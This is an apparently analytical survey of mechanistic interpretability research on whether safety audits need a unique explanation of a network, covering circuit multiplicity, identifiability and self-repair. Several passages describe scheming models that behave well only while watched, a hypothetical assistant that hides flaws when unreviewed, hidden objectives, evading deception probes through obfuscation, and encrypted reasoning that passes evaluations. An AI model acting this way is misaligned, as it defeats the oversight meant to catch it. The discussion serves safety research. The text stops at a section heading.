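# Whether Safety Assurance from Interpretability Requires a Unique Explanation of the Network

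## What a unique explanation is, and what safety assurance asks of one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Developers train networks rather than program them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure a network follows. Much of the interest in this work comes from safety. If researchers could learn why a model behaves as it does, that might help them judge how it will behave once people rely on it.

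Suppose an auditor wants to know why a coding assistant sometimes fails to report a security flaw. She finds a small group of components inside the model that reproduces the failures on every test case. She thinks the group tracks file length and that the cause is harmless, because the model simply misses things in long files. A second auditor runs the same tests on the model and finds a different group that fits exactly as well. He thinks this group tracks whether a human will review the code. The long files in the test cases were also the ones nobody would review, so the auditors cannot use these tests to distinguish between the two explanations. Can the first auditor's finding still count as evidence that the model is safe?

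The case is invented, but researchers have run into milder versions of it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) deliberately produced this disagreement using a small language model, GPT-2 small, and the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran the same analysis software under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a conclusion, 41.1% attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and 28.5% attributed it to a few components in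 the late layers. Part of this variation arose because different settings selected groups of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only groups of equal size, and only by which layers they were in, two analysts would still disagree 27% of the time. The measure of success was also one of the settings that varied, so the competing answers had not all passed the same test, which makes this disagreement less serious than the one between the two auditors.

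### Explanations, circuits and interventions

An explanation has two parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call them the "what", the algorithm that the network supposedly carries out, and the "where", the place in the network where it does so. In their example, a vision network recognises rectangles by using some parts to detect edges, others to detect right angles, and a last part to check that there are four right angles. A list of those steps that doesn't say which neurons perform them is incomplete because it lacks the "where".

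The "where" usually takes the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that, on the researcher's hypothesis, produces the behaviour. The simplest test is to run the circuit by itself, with everything else removed, and compare it with the full network. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

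A circuit error of zero means perfect imitation on the inputs tested. It carries no guarantee about any others.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal values, made to see its effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". With 18 selected neurons removed, it answers "Simba", but with 18 random neurons removed, it still answers "Scar" confidently. The effect of an intervention depends heavily on which values replace the originals. In Yavuz's tests on a much smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city over a wrong one by 27%. Giving the same neurons the values they take on other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The model depended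 on those neurons, but they seem to have carried no information about the particular question.

Swapping in values from another input also allows a stricter test that checks the algorithm as well as the location. For example, a network might compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A researcher proposes an algorithm in which step P checks whether at least one input is 1, step Q checks whether both are, and the output is 1 if P is true and Q is false. She claims that a certain neuron carries the result of P.

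To test the claim she runs the network on (1,0), where P is true, and records that neuron's value. Then she runs the network on (0,0), where the answer is normally 0, and overwrites the neuron with the recorded value. On her algorithm P is now true and Q is still false, so the output should change to 1. If it does, the swap counts in her favour. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore sixteen ordered pairs of inputs to swap between. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of those swaps on which the network's output matches the output the algorithm gives after the same swap:

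IIA(P) = (swaps on which network and algorithm agree) / 16

An IIA of 1 for every step means the explanation correctly predicts the result of every swap. Larger networks have too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers sample pairs.

### Two ways to search

Researchers look for explanations in two ways. In one, which Méloux and colleagues call where-then-what, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. A large network has too many possible circuits to check them all, so practical methods score components one at a time to decide which to include. To interpret the circuit, researchers study what activates each component and work out what it might be doing.

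In the what-then-where approach, the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, then searches the network for neurons whose values behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps, using IIA to score the match. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between finding roles for given components and finding components for given roles.

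Both approaches can miss a rival explanation. A circuit search can stop as soon as one circuit fits, because the test doesn't require finding a second. An algorithm search can only confirm algorithms that somebody has proposed, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose the candidates. The first auditor will not test whether the model tracks human review if it never occurs to her that it might.

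### Identifiability

The two auditors lack what statisticians call identifiability. The parameters of a statistical model are identifiable when data could, in principle, determine a single set of values for them. Suppose a model predicts y as (a + b) times x. Data can determine the sum a + b, but no amount of data can determine a and b separately, because a = 1 and b = 4 make exactly the same predictions as a = 2 and b = 3. Méloux and colleagues extend the idea to explanations, citing a 1971 paper by the economist Thomas Rothenberg. In their sense, an explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards.

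*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this a precise form. The researcher fixes a distribution μ of questions about the network (what would it output if this neuron had that value?), a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

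The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, ignoring differences due to symmetries that the researcher declared acceptable beforehand. IIA is a special case, equal to 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps and the answers are scored as right or wrong.

On this definition, identifiability depends on the questions and the admissible explanations as much as on the network, so better questions can rule out rival explanations. If the two auditors add some short files that nobody will review, one of their explanations may fit better than the other. Their case is an example of underspecification, where many explanations fit the data because the auditors have observed too little or allowed explanations that are too flexible. In overdetermination, by contrast, the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, so two circuits can both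 fit because both are present.

### Faithful, complete, understandable and still not unique

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose five dimensions for judging interpretability claims: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Uniqueness is not one of them, and an explanation's scores on these five, however high, would not guarantee that it is unique.

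An explanation is faithful when it matches the network's behaviour. For example, a network might have two neurons that each copy the input, and an output that switches on if either neuron is on. A circuit containing only the first neuron reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only the second.

Something similar happens in language models that weren't built to demonstrate it. In three small models, Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a one-step question into a two-step question, then did the same for every one of the 4,096 subsets of those neurons. In 17 of the 28 question chains where copying all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Yavuz inferred these changes from the models' scores for the competing answers and did not check them in generated text. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason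 to expect this result. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a network that some very different circuits must produce nearly the same internal result. A small difference in that internal result changes the answer only if the competing answers were nearly tied.

Completeness means that nothing relevant is left out. In the two-neuron network, the circuit that contains both neurons is complete, and that settles the "where". The "what" can stay open even so. Méloux and colleagues list 24 different readings of a single five-neuron circuit in an XOR network. Every reading assigns a logic gate to all five neurons, and every one is consistent with the neurons' activity. (Their full counts come from enumerating explanations of very small networks.)

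Requiring that humans can understand an explanation does not make it unique either. One can describe XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first alone, or the second alone". Each description fits in a line and lets a reader predict every output, which is how Barez and colleagues would test understandability, but the two involve different intermediate steps.

Stability is perhaps the property most easily confused with uniqueness. A stable method returns the same answer on repeated runs, but it can do so by always breaking ties between explanations the same way. A unique explanation can also lack the other virtues. If every admissible explanation fits the network badly, one may still fit less badly than the rest and so be unique.

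### When a second explanation is a rival

Having more than one explanation of a network is sometimes harmless. In the XOR algorithm, the researcher could replace "at least one input is 1" with "neither input is 1" and adjust the last step to match. This relabelling leaves the computation unchanged, so Méloux and colleagues exclude relabellings when they count circuit readings. Explanations at different levels of detail can also both be true of one machine, such as "it adds the two numbers" and "it adds column by column and carries". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level always yields another interpretation.

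Méloux and colleagues say that two explanations conflict only when they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Conflicting explanations are rivals if they also pass the same tests equally well. The two auditors' accounts are rivals because they posit different algorithms.

Conflicts over location alone are harder to judge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in the Pythia family of language models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, that differ in structure but do the same job, and treats them as interchangeable samples of one mechanism. Mahale checked whether this could explain the disagreement in GPT-2 small and found that it could not, because the circuits there got different examples right, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect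 agreement). Both findings may be correct, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs and Mahale varied the analyst's settings.

Which differences between explanations matter also depends on what the explanation is for. A duplicate pathway hardly matters for forecasting ordinary outputs, but it can keep a dangerous behaviour going after someone removes a circuit to disable it. This is a good reason for analysts to declare in advance which differences they will count as harmless, since otherwise they can dismiss any inconvenient rival explanation as a relabelling.

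### What audits and safety cases ask for

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. For example, a model might have learned to produce answers that its graders will score highly, whether or not they are correct, and might deny this when asked. Ordinary testing can miss such a goal when pursuing it produces the same output as following instructions.

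An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives, including hidden ones. Auditors can question the model, search its training data or examine its internals, and researchers have practiced all three methods on models with deliberately planted objectives. In an audit, evidence from the internals takes the form of a claim about why the model behaves as it does, like the first auditor's claim about file length.

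A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check. An explanation of a model might support the claim that its good behaviour in testing comes from a mechanism that will also operate in deployment. That claim covers untested inputs, where two explanations that gave the same predictions throughout testing can give different ones.

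One position holds that safety assurance needs an explanation that the evidence singles out, because a rival explanation that passes the same tests may imply something worse about cases nobody has examined. The other holds that a predictive description is enough, meaning an account that correctly predicts the relevant behaviour, including under interventions, even if other accounts do too. This is close to how Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or meet other practical goals.

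## How many explanations fit one network

To check whether an explanation is unique, researchers have to search for every alternative, which is only practical in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a network with just two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR. They searched it in both of the ways researchers search larger models, first for circuits and then for algorithms.

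### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

A circuit here is any subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output. When every circuit was tested on its own, 85 had a circuit error of zero.

Next they interpreted each of the 85 circuits. A neuron's value can be any number, but a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so reading a neuron as a gate means choosing a cut-off. Values above it count as 1 and values below it as 0. Working from the inputs towards the output, they recorded every cut-off at which a neuron's values matched some logic gate applied to the neurons feeding into it. Where several gates matched, they followed up each one. On average a circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations, or about 45,500 in total across the 85.

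For the second search, they wrote down two algorithms for XOR and tried assigning the intermediate steps of each to groups of neurons. Such an assignment, which they call a mapping, is perfect if every step has an IIA of 1. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, 159 in total, not counting any that another mapping subsumed.

All of these tests already required a perfect score, so the researchers could not have ruled out the extra explanations by demanding a higher one.

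### Two interpretations worked by hand

Méloux and colleagues print complete lists of explanations for part of a second XOR network of the same size, including the 24 readings of a five-neuron circuit mentioned earlier. Two of those readings are simple enough to compare by hand to see how much they differ.

The circuit's first hidden layer has two neurons, N1 and N2. The listed cut-offs imply that each takes its highest value when neither input is on, a middle value when exactly one is on, and its lowest value when both are on. A low cut-off therefore makes either neuron look like a detector for "not both", and a high cut-off makes it look like one for "neither".

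| Inputs | Value of N1 and of N2 | "Not both" (low cut-off) | "Neither" (high cut-off) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | highest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0,1 or 1,0 | middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,1 | lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one reading, N1 carries "not both" and N2 carries "neither"; the other reverses these roles. In both, the rest of the circuit outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, meaning that exactly one input is on. Both readings fit the neurons' activity on all four inputs, so the test that produced the list does not rule out either one.

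Swapping in a value from another input can distinguish the two readings of N1. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0,1), where the output is 1, and overwrites N1 with the value it had on (0,0). If N1 carries "not both", the output should stay 1, because "not both" is true of both inputs. If N1 carries "neither", the swap changes it from false to true, so the output should drop to 0. At least one reading must therefore be wrong about this swap.

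Méloux and colleagues also searched for algorithms in the same network, testing all 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. Swaps ruled out 52 of them, and the remaining four had twelve perfect mappings in total. All twelve put "both", or its negation "not both", in N2, and none puts it in N1. So the second reading passes the stricter test and the first seems to fail it, although these swaps took place in the whole network rather than in the circuit alone.

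Even so, rival explanations remain. An explanation can place the step "at least one input is on" in N1 or in a third neuron outside the circuit, and each placement has an IIA of 1.

The lists also often describe the same behavior in different ways. Many of the 24 readings differ only in what a neuron would do with a combination of signals it never receives. For example, one reading has the output neuron ignore one of its two incoming signals, while another has it require that signal to be on. When the network runs normally, the signal is always on when it would matter. If readings that give every neuron the same values on the four inputs are counted as one, the 24 shrink to six.

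The twelve mappings also reduce to six. The four surviving formulas form two pairs, and within each pair one formula is the other with its intermediate steps negated, even though the search was meant to exclude such trivial variants. The same sorting would presumably reduce the total of 45,500, though it is hard to guess by how much. Méloux and colleagues' totals therefore exaggerate the amount of conflict, but their claim that the explanation is not unique still holds.

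### Wider networks and networks with more to do

When Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The increase wasn't obvious in advance, because a larger network has more places to put an algorithm but may also use only a small fraction of its neurons. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

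Some of this growth is inevitable, because the number of subsets grows much faster than the number of neurons. But the result does show that the tests don't become selective enough to compensate.

With the width fixed at three, the researchers trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. This is probably the best reason to think that toy networks exaggerate the problem, since a language model uses the same components for a vast number of tasks.

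Changing the training made less difference. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of mappings for each algorithm. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations that fit.

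The researchers also tried a more realistic task, telling handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s in MNIST images. The network had 784 inputs and five hidden layers, the last three with only three neurons each. They enumerated the circuits in that small final part and found 3,209 valid ones. Any circuit that works for the front of the network can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. However, these circuits differ only in the last few layers, so they reveal little about the large layers that process the image.

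The counts are too low in some respects. The experiments on width and number of tasks tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. The search for interpretations also assigned each logic gate to a single neuron, although a gate could be spread across several.

A more serious limitation is that XOR has only four possible inputs, and every explanation that passes gets all four right. Rival explanations of such a network can disagree about its internal workings and about interventions, but not about its ordinary behaviour. The two auditors' explanations, however, may predict different behaviour on untested inputs. A Boolean task leaves no inputs untested, so it cannot show how often that happens.

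*All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds that a circuit in a toy network is a different kind of object from one in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not hold in larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears there should show why.

### Backup components and self-repair

Language models are much too large for this kind of enumeration, but researchers have found that they contain backup components. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found several attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that copy the right name to the output. They also found backup heads, which are normally largely inactive but start copying the name when researchers remove the main heads. As *All Circuits Lead to Rome* recounts, McGrath and colleagues also found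 in 2023 that when they removed an important head or layer, another component compensated. They called this the hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair.

Self-repair can produce two circuits for one behaviour. One contains the main heads, and the other leaves them out and works through the backups. Both accurately describe what the network can do, but only the first describes what it normally does. An analyst can tell them apart by checking which heads are active in the undisturbed model. The greater risk is that an analyst who removes a head and sees the answer barely change may decide that the head is unimportant, when a backup has replaced it.

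*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that self-repair cannot account for all the multiplicity in GPT-2. The researchers searched for a set of connections that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and had only 96 in common, yet each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. Twenty searches with the penalty produced sets that shared just 11 connections and had an average accuracy of 99.6%. On eight other standard tasks, the two sets overlapped by 5% to 11%.

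The researchers conclude that several mechanisms are active at once during normal operation. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it silences more than 96% of a model's connections, and a set of connections that can do the task alone may contribute little when the rest of the model is running.

The test is also lenient, since it counts a sentence as correct whenever the right name scores higher than the wrong one, and guessing would succeed half the time. When the researchers used another search method to find circuits that were good at choosing between the names, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they instead required the circuits to match the model's predictions across its whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. The stricter standard ruled out some of the alternatives but was still far from leaving only one.

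### Neuron groups and the model's confidence

Yavuz's experiment with two-step riddles, described earlier, also shows when alternatives are most common. Yavuz wrote twenty riddles, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. For each model, Yavuz kept the ten or eleven riddles it could answer with a reasonable margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the right answer (here, Scar) and its score for the intermediate one (Simba).

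For each riddle, Yavuz picked 12 neurons that seemed to have a strong effect on this margin. Copying their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 riddles for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Copying the values of 12 random neurons did not have this effect in any riddle.

The full group was rarely necessary to change the answer. On the Lion King riddle, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Two separate subsets could each change the answer in 17 cases: 3 of the 10 riddles where the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

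These alternatives were much more common when the model was unsure. Separate subsets could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 riddles with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. In the other nine, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results. Qwen also had the largest margins and the fewest alternatives, so the pattern may partly reflect a difference between models.

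The pattern has a simple explanation, however, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Yavuz found that a scaled sum of their individual effects accounts for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons will change the answer, and the 12 contain two groups of five that don't overlap. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The two separate groups of five would be portions of one influence, each large enough to change a nearly tied answer, rather than two mechanisms in any interesting sense.

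That makes most of the multiplicity in this study look like redundancy. The confident answers may still have other explanations, because Yavuz searched only within 12 chosen neurons and intervened only at the last position in the text. Yavuz also describes the results as pilot-scale.

The same experiment shows a harmless way to get several circuits. A group of neurons selected for one riddle had almost the same pattern of effects on rephrasings of that riddle, but little effect on other riddles. An analyst who studied the Lion King riddle and one who studied the Eiffel Tower riddle would report different neurons, and both could be right, because they would be explaining the network's answers to different riddles.

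### Phantom specialisation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. In its main task, copying, a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should predict D. The researchers made four versions of this task, each using words of a different frequency, from rarer to more common, and a fifth that mixed them. They ran a standard circuit-finding program three times on each version in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

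The ACDC program removes connections whose loss barely affects the output. In the largest model, circuits for different versions overlapped by only 37% on average. Someone comparing diagrams of these circuits might well conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

To test that conclusion, the researchers took the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one version and added them to the core that all five versions shared. The added connections raised accuracy on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on their own version. Connections specialised for rare words would have improved copying mainly for rare words. The paper calls this mismatch phantom specialisation, meaning a difference in structure without a matching difference in function.

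Much of the structural difference was noise from the program. When the researchers ran it three times on the same version in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared every time, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's test examples. In every model except the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five versions recovered 99% of the full circuits' advantage over the shared core.

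A result like this could simply mean that the test cannot detect real specialisation. To check this, the researchers trained small models to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start. In six of these models, they first confirmed, by deleting components, that the two procedures relied on different parts. The test worked as it should in those six models, and connections specific to one procedure gave no benefit on the other.

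The main finding also held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Connections from one version helped the other versions 94% to 99% as much as those versions' own connections did. Only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own version, and that advantage was about two percentage points.

The case for "one mechanism" is strong but incomplete for copying, where the shared core includes the heads that earlier work had linked to this skill. In the largest model, circuits found using more common words solved only 72% of the rarer-word examples, while circuits found using rarer words solved 92% of the common-word examples. The paper attributes this gap to the common-word circuits being smaller. On the agreement task, the gap was reversed in four of the five models.

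Swapping the model's internal state between versions also gives weaker evidence than it seems to. The output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But the swaps worked best in late layers, in one case layer 23 of 24, where the state may already contain the finished answer. If it does, the output would follow the swap no matter how the model reached that answer.

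### How much of this is real conflict

Nearly all of the evidence from language models is about where in the network a computation happens. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds different sets of connections but does not show that they carry out different algorithms. Yavuz finds interchangeable groups of neurons and does not claim to recover circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the algorithm appears to be the same throughout. The clear conflicts over which algorithm a network carries out come from experiments on toy networks. In those experiments, swaps can settle some of the conflicts, and rival explanations necessarily predict the same ordinary behaviour.

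Most of the known multiplicity of explanations is less alarming than the raw counts suggest, but not all of it is harmless. The competing circuits that Mahale found in GPT-2 small, for example, were not interchangeable. Structural differences can therefore reflect differences in function in some experiments but not in others, and an auditor who sees only the structure cannot tell which is the case.

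Networks that behave identically can also differ in mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried the answer, meaning that swapping those units' values changed the output correctly more than 90% of the time. The set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Because the comparison is between networks, each could still have a unique explanation. But the result suggests that an explanation established for one trained model may not hold for a retrained version that behaves identically.

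*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three reasons why an analyst might find several circuits. The search program may be unstable, several small circuits may each be enough to represent one computation, or the model may contain several independent pathways (overdetermination). The paper's evidence directly supports the first two reasons and is consistent with the third, but does not establish it. To test for overdetermination, researchers would have to disable several of the circuits in the intact model and see whether the behaviour persists.

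## The case that assurance needs a unique explanation

Few researchers have explicitly argued that safety assurance needs a unique explanation. More often they write as if there were only one to find. Méloux and colleagues collect examples from papers on circuits, such as a 2022 study in which Wang and colleagues write of discovering "the circuit" for the name task in GPT-2 small. The phrase is weak evidence that they believed the explanation was unique, since "the circuit" may just mean the one they found. They also reported the backup heads described earlier, so they knew that more than one set of heads could copy the name.

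Méloux and colleagues trace the assumption that an explanation must be unique partly to psychology. People like explanations that unify their observations, and incompatible explanations leave them feeling that they haven't understood. This may be why researchers expect a unique explanation, but it isn't a reason for a safety argument to require one.

The arguments that might show assurance needs a unique explanation mostly come from supporters of ambitious interpretability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, gives the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, which requires a complete explanation. Barez and colleagues likewise list ambitious and pragmatic interpretability among six approaches that trade off completeness, cost and applicability. But a network could have more than one complete explanation. Each argument for deeper understanding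 therefore has to be checked for whether, if sound, it would show that assurance needs a unique explanation, or only one that is faithful, complete or general, meaning that it holds beyond the inputs and models tested.

### Telling a scheming model from an honest one

A scheming model behaves well while people are checking it so that it can pursue a different goal later. An honest model also behaves well, so the two can get identical test results. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei compares testing for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but it is obviously unreliable. He concludes that developers need to see inside their models much more clearly.

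Gao makes the same point with a comparison from programming. A programmer can look for a bug by adding lines that print values, but each experiment yields little information, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. When she uses a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, she suddenly notices that many of her assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in a similar way with hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming.

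This argument requires evidence that distinguishes an honest model from a scheming one. Behaviour was inadequate because both hypotheses predicted it, and measurements of the internals are inadequate too if both hypotheses predict them. An auditor who has a harmless explanation therefore also needs to know that no explanation involving scheming fits equally well. She doesn't need to exclude every other rival, because only the answer to the safety question has to be unique. If ten explanations fit the evidence and the model is honest according to all ten, she can conclude that it is honest.

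Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a case where researchers did exclude a particular rival explanation. Chris Olah and colleagues had found neurons in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that seemed to detect curves but might instead have been detecting a limited set of curved objects. The team tested the neurons on artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or fill, which counted against the rival explanation.

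Olah's team also built a curve detector by hand, setting its weights according to their explanation, and it responded to images much as the original neurons did. This test shows that the proposed algorithm could produce those responses, but not whether another algorithm could too. The artificial images were more useful for ruling out a rival explanation, but the team could only choose them because somebody had thought of that rival.

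Olah (2023) warns in *Interpretability Dreams* that researchers who start from a plausible hypothesis can easily find illusory support for it. Suppose someone expects an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector and looks for it by training a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values) on one layer. That layer may detect only snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict dog heads very well, so the probe will seem to have found a dog-head detector one layer before the real one.

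Olah proposes starting from the smallest parts of the network and working upwards. He argues that claims about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning, and that these could serve as a foundation for checking larger claims. This would probably correct the dog-head mistake, where the probe measured whether information about dog heads was available in the layer, but the claim was that the layer computes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of mismatch as a separate problem from having several explanations that fit.

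The remedy does less for the problem of rivals, which Méloux and colleagues found even in their tiny XOR networks.

Another objection is that the argument holds behavioural testing to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this an isolated demand for rigour and recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards. The objection seems right about current methods. Even if behavioural tests can't identify a scheming model, examining its internals may not work either.

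### Knowing when a safety method will stop working

Gao's second argument is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works today may fail on them. Gao compares relying on a method without knowing why it works to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again, which leaves the programmer with no idea what would break it next. Someone who knows why a method works has a better sense of which changes would make it fail, or may at least get some warning.

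Suppose training stops a model from giving false answers. One explanation is that the training removed whatever produced them. Another is that it added a check that blocks them, but only when a prompt resembles those used in training. Both explanations fit every result so far, but only the second implies that the training will fail on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who accepts the first explanation without ruling out the second therefore does not know when the training will fail.

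So this argument also gives a reason to exclude rival explanations that differ on when the method will fail. But she might get the warning she needs from either of two explanations that put the same check in different neurons.

Kästner and Crook apply similar reasoning to unfamiliar inputs. A deployed system can meet far more inputs than anyone could test, so they conclude that safety requires understanding how the system's parts work together as a whole. They also cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system would have to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations.

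Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this mistake. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that responded to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

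But one discovery about some of CLIP's neurons was enough to predict this failure, so the example doesn't show that safety requires understanding the whole system. The prediction also didn't depend on ruling out other accounts of those neurons. Kästner and Crook accept that relatively abstract descriptions will often be sufficient. But they suggest that it may be reasonable to require "some degree of mechanistic explainability" before society adopts technologies that could be consequential and hard to reverse. This comes close to making explanation a condition of deployment, but it doesn't require the explanation to be unique.

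Uniqueness also would not make an explanation of one model apply to the next, as the 30 recurrent networks described earlier suggest. It would help if the same features and circuits recurred across different networks, which Olah calls universality. He expects this to hold to some extent, though many of his examples come from vision models. Kästner and Crook add a theoretical reason for optimism, a principle proposed by Cao and Yamins. It implies that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways.

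There is also some practical evidence that explanations can transfer to new kinds of system. Induction heads help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, their discovery led to better state space models, which have a different design. Apparently, no one had first shown that the induction-head explanation was the only one.

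A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised the possibility that each small region of the data might have its own valid explanation, with no single explanation that holds for all of them. In a modest example from Yavuz, the neurons that mattered for one riddle had little effect on the others. Even if every regional explanation were unique, an auditor would still know nothing about the regions nobody had studied.

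### Models that learn to evade a signal

Many practical safety methods look for a signal of bad behaviour and then try to reduce it. For example, developers might train a probe to detect deceptive reasoning, then penalise the model during training whenever the probe detects it. Training can lower the penalty by removing the deceptive reasoning or by shifting it into a form that the probe misses. Researchers call the second outcome obfuscation.

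Another commenter on Gao's post argues that obfuscation limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can become. Developers can slow obfuscation by using the interpretability signal less directly, but any use of the signal creates some pressure towards it. The commenter thinks ambitious interpretability would have a higher limit because developers who understood what was going wrong could fix the cause, and because an explanation based on deeper understanding may be harder to evade under the same pressure. The second reason is a conjecture, and the comment offers no experiment to support it.

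When the probe stops detecting deception, developers need to know whether the deception is gone or has moved elsewhere in the network. To find out, they would need a complete account of the forms it could take there. Even a unique and perfectly accurate explanation of one pathway would not be enough, because a duplicate pathway could keep the deception going.

Another comment describes a worse case, in which a model encrypts its reasoning and passes every evaluation. The commenter presents this as a problem for pragmatic and behavioural methods, but it would also be a serious problem for ambitious interpretability. A complete account of the network would presumably include the mechanism that decodes the hidden reasoning, but researchers would still have to find that mechanism and recognise what it does.

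In 2026 the debate turned to researchers' incentives. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* responds to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its move towards judging research by results on safety-relevant tasks. The post argues that methods which use a model's internals require more resources than behavioural methods but have to beat them on the same tasks, so research survives if it scores well, whether or not it led to any understanding.

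The post's example is a method that translates a network's internal values into sentences. Researchers cannot trace which part of those values led to a sentence, and the translating model can invent reasoning. Invented reasoning is a problem with faithfulness, because the explanation would be false even if it were the only one available.

### Ruling out hidden structure

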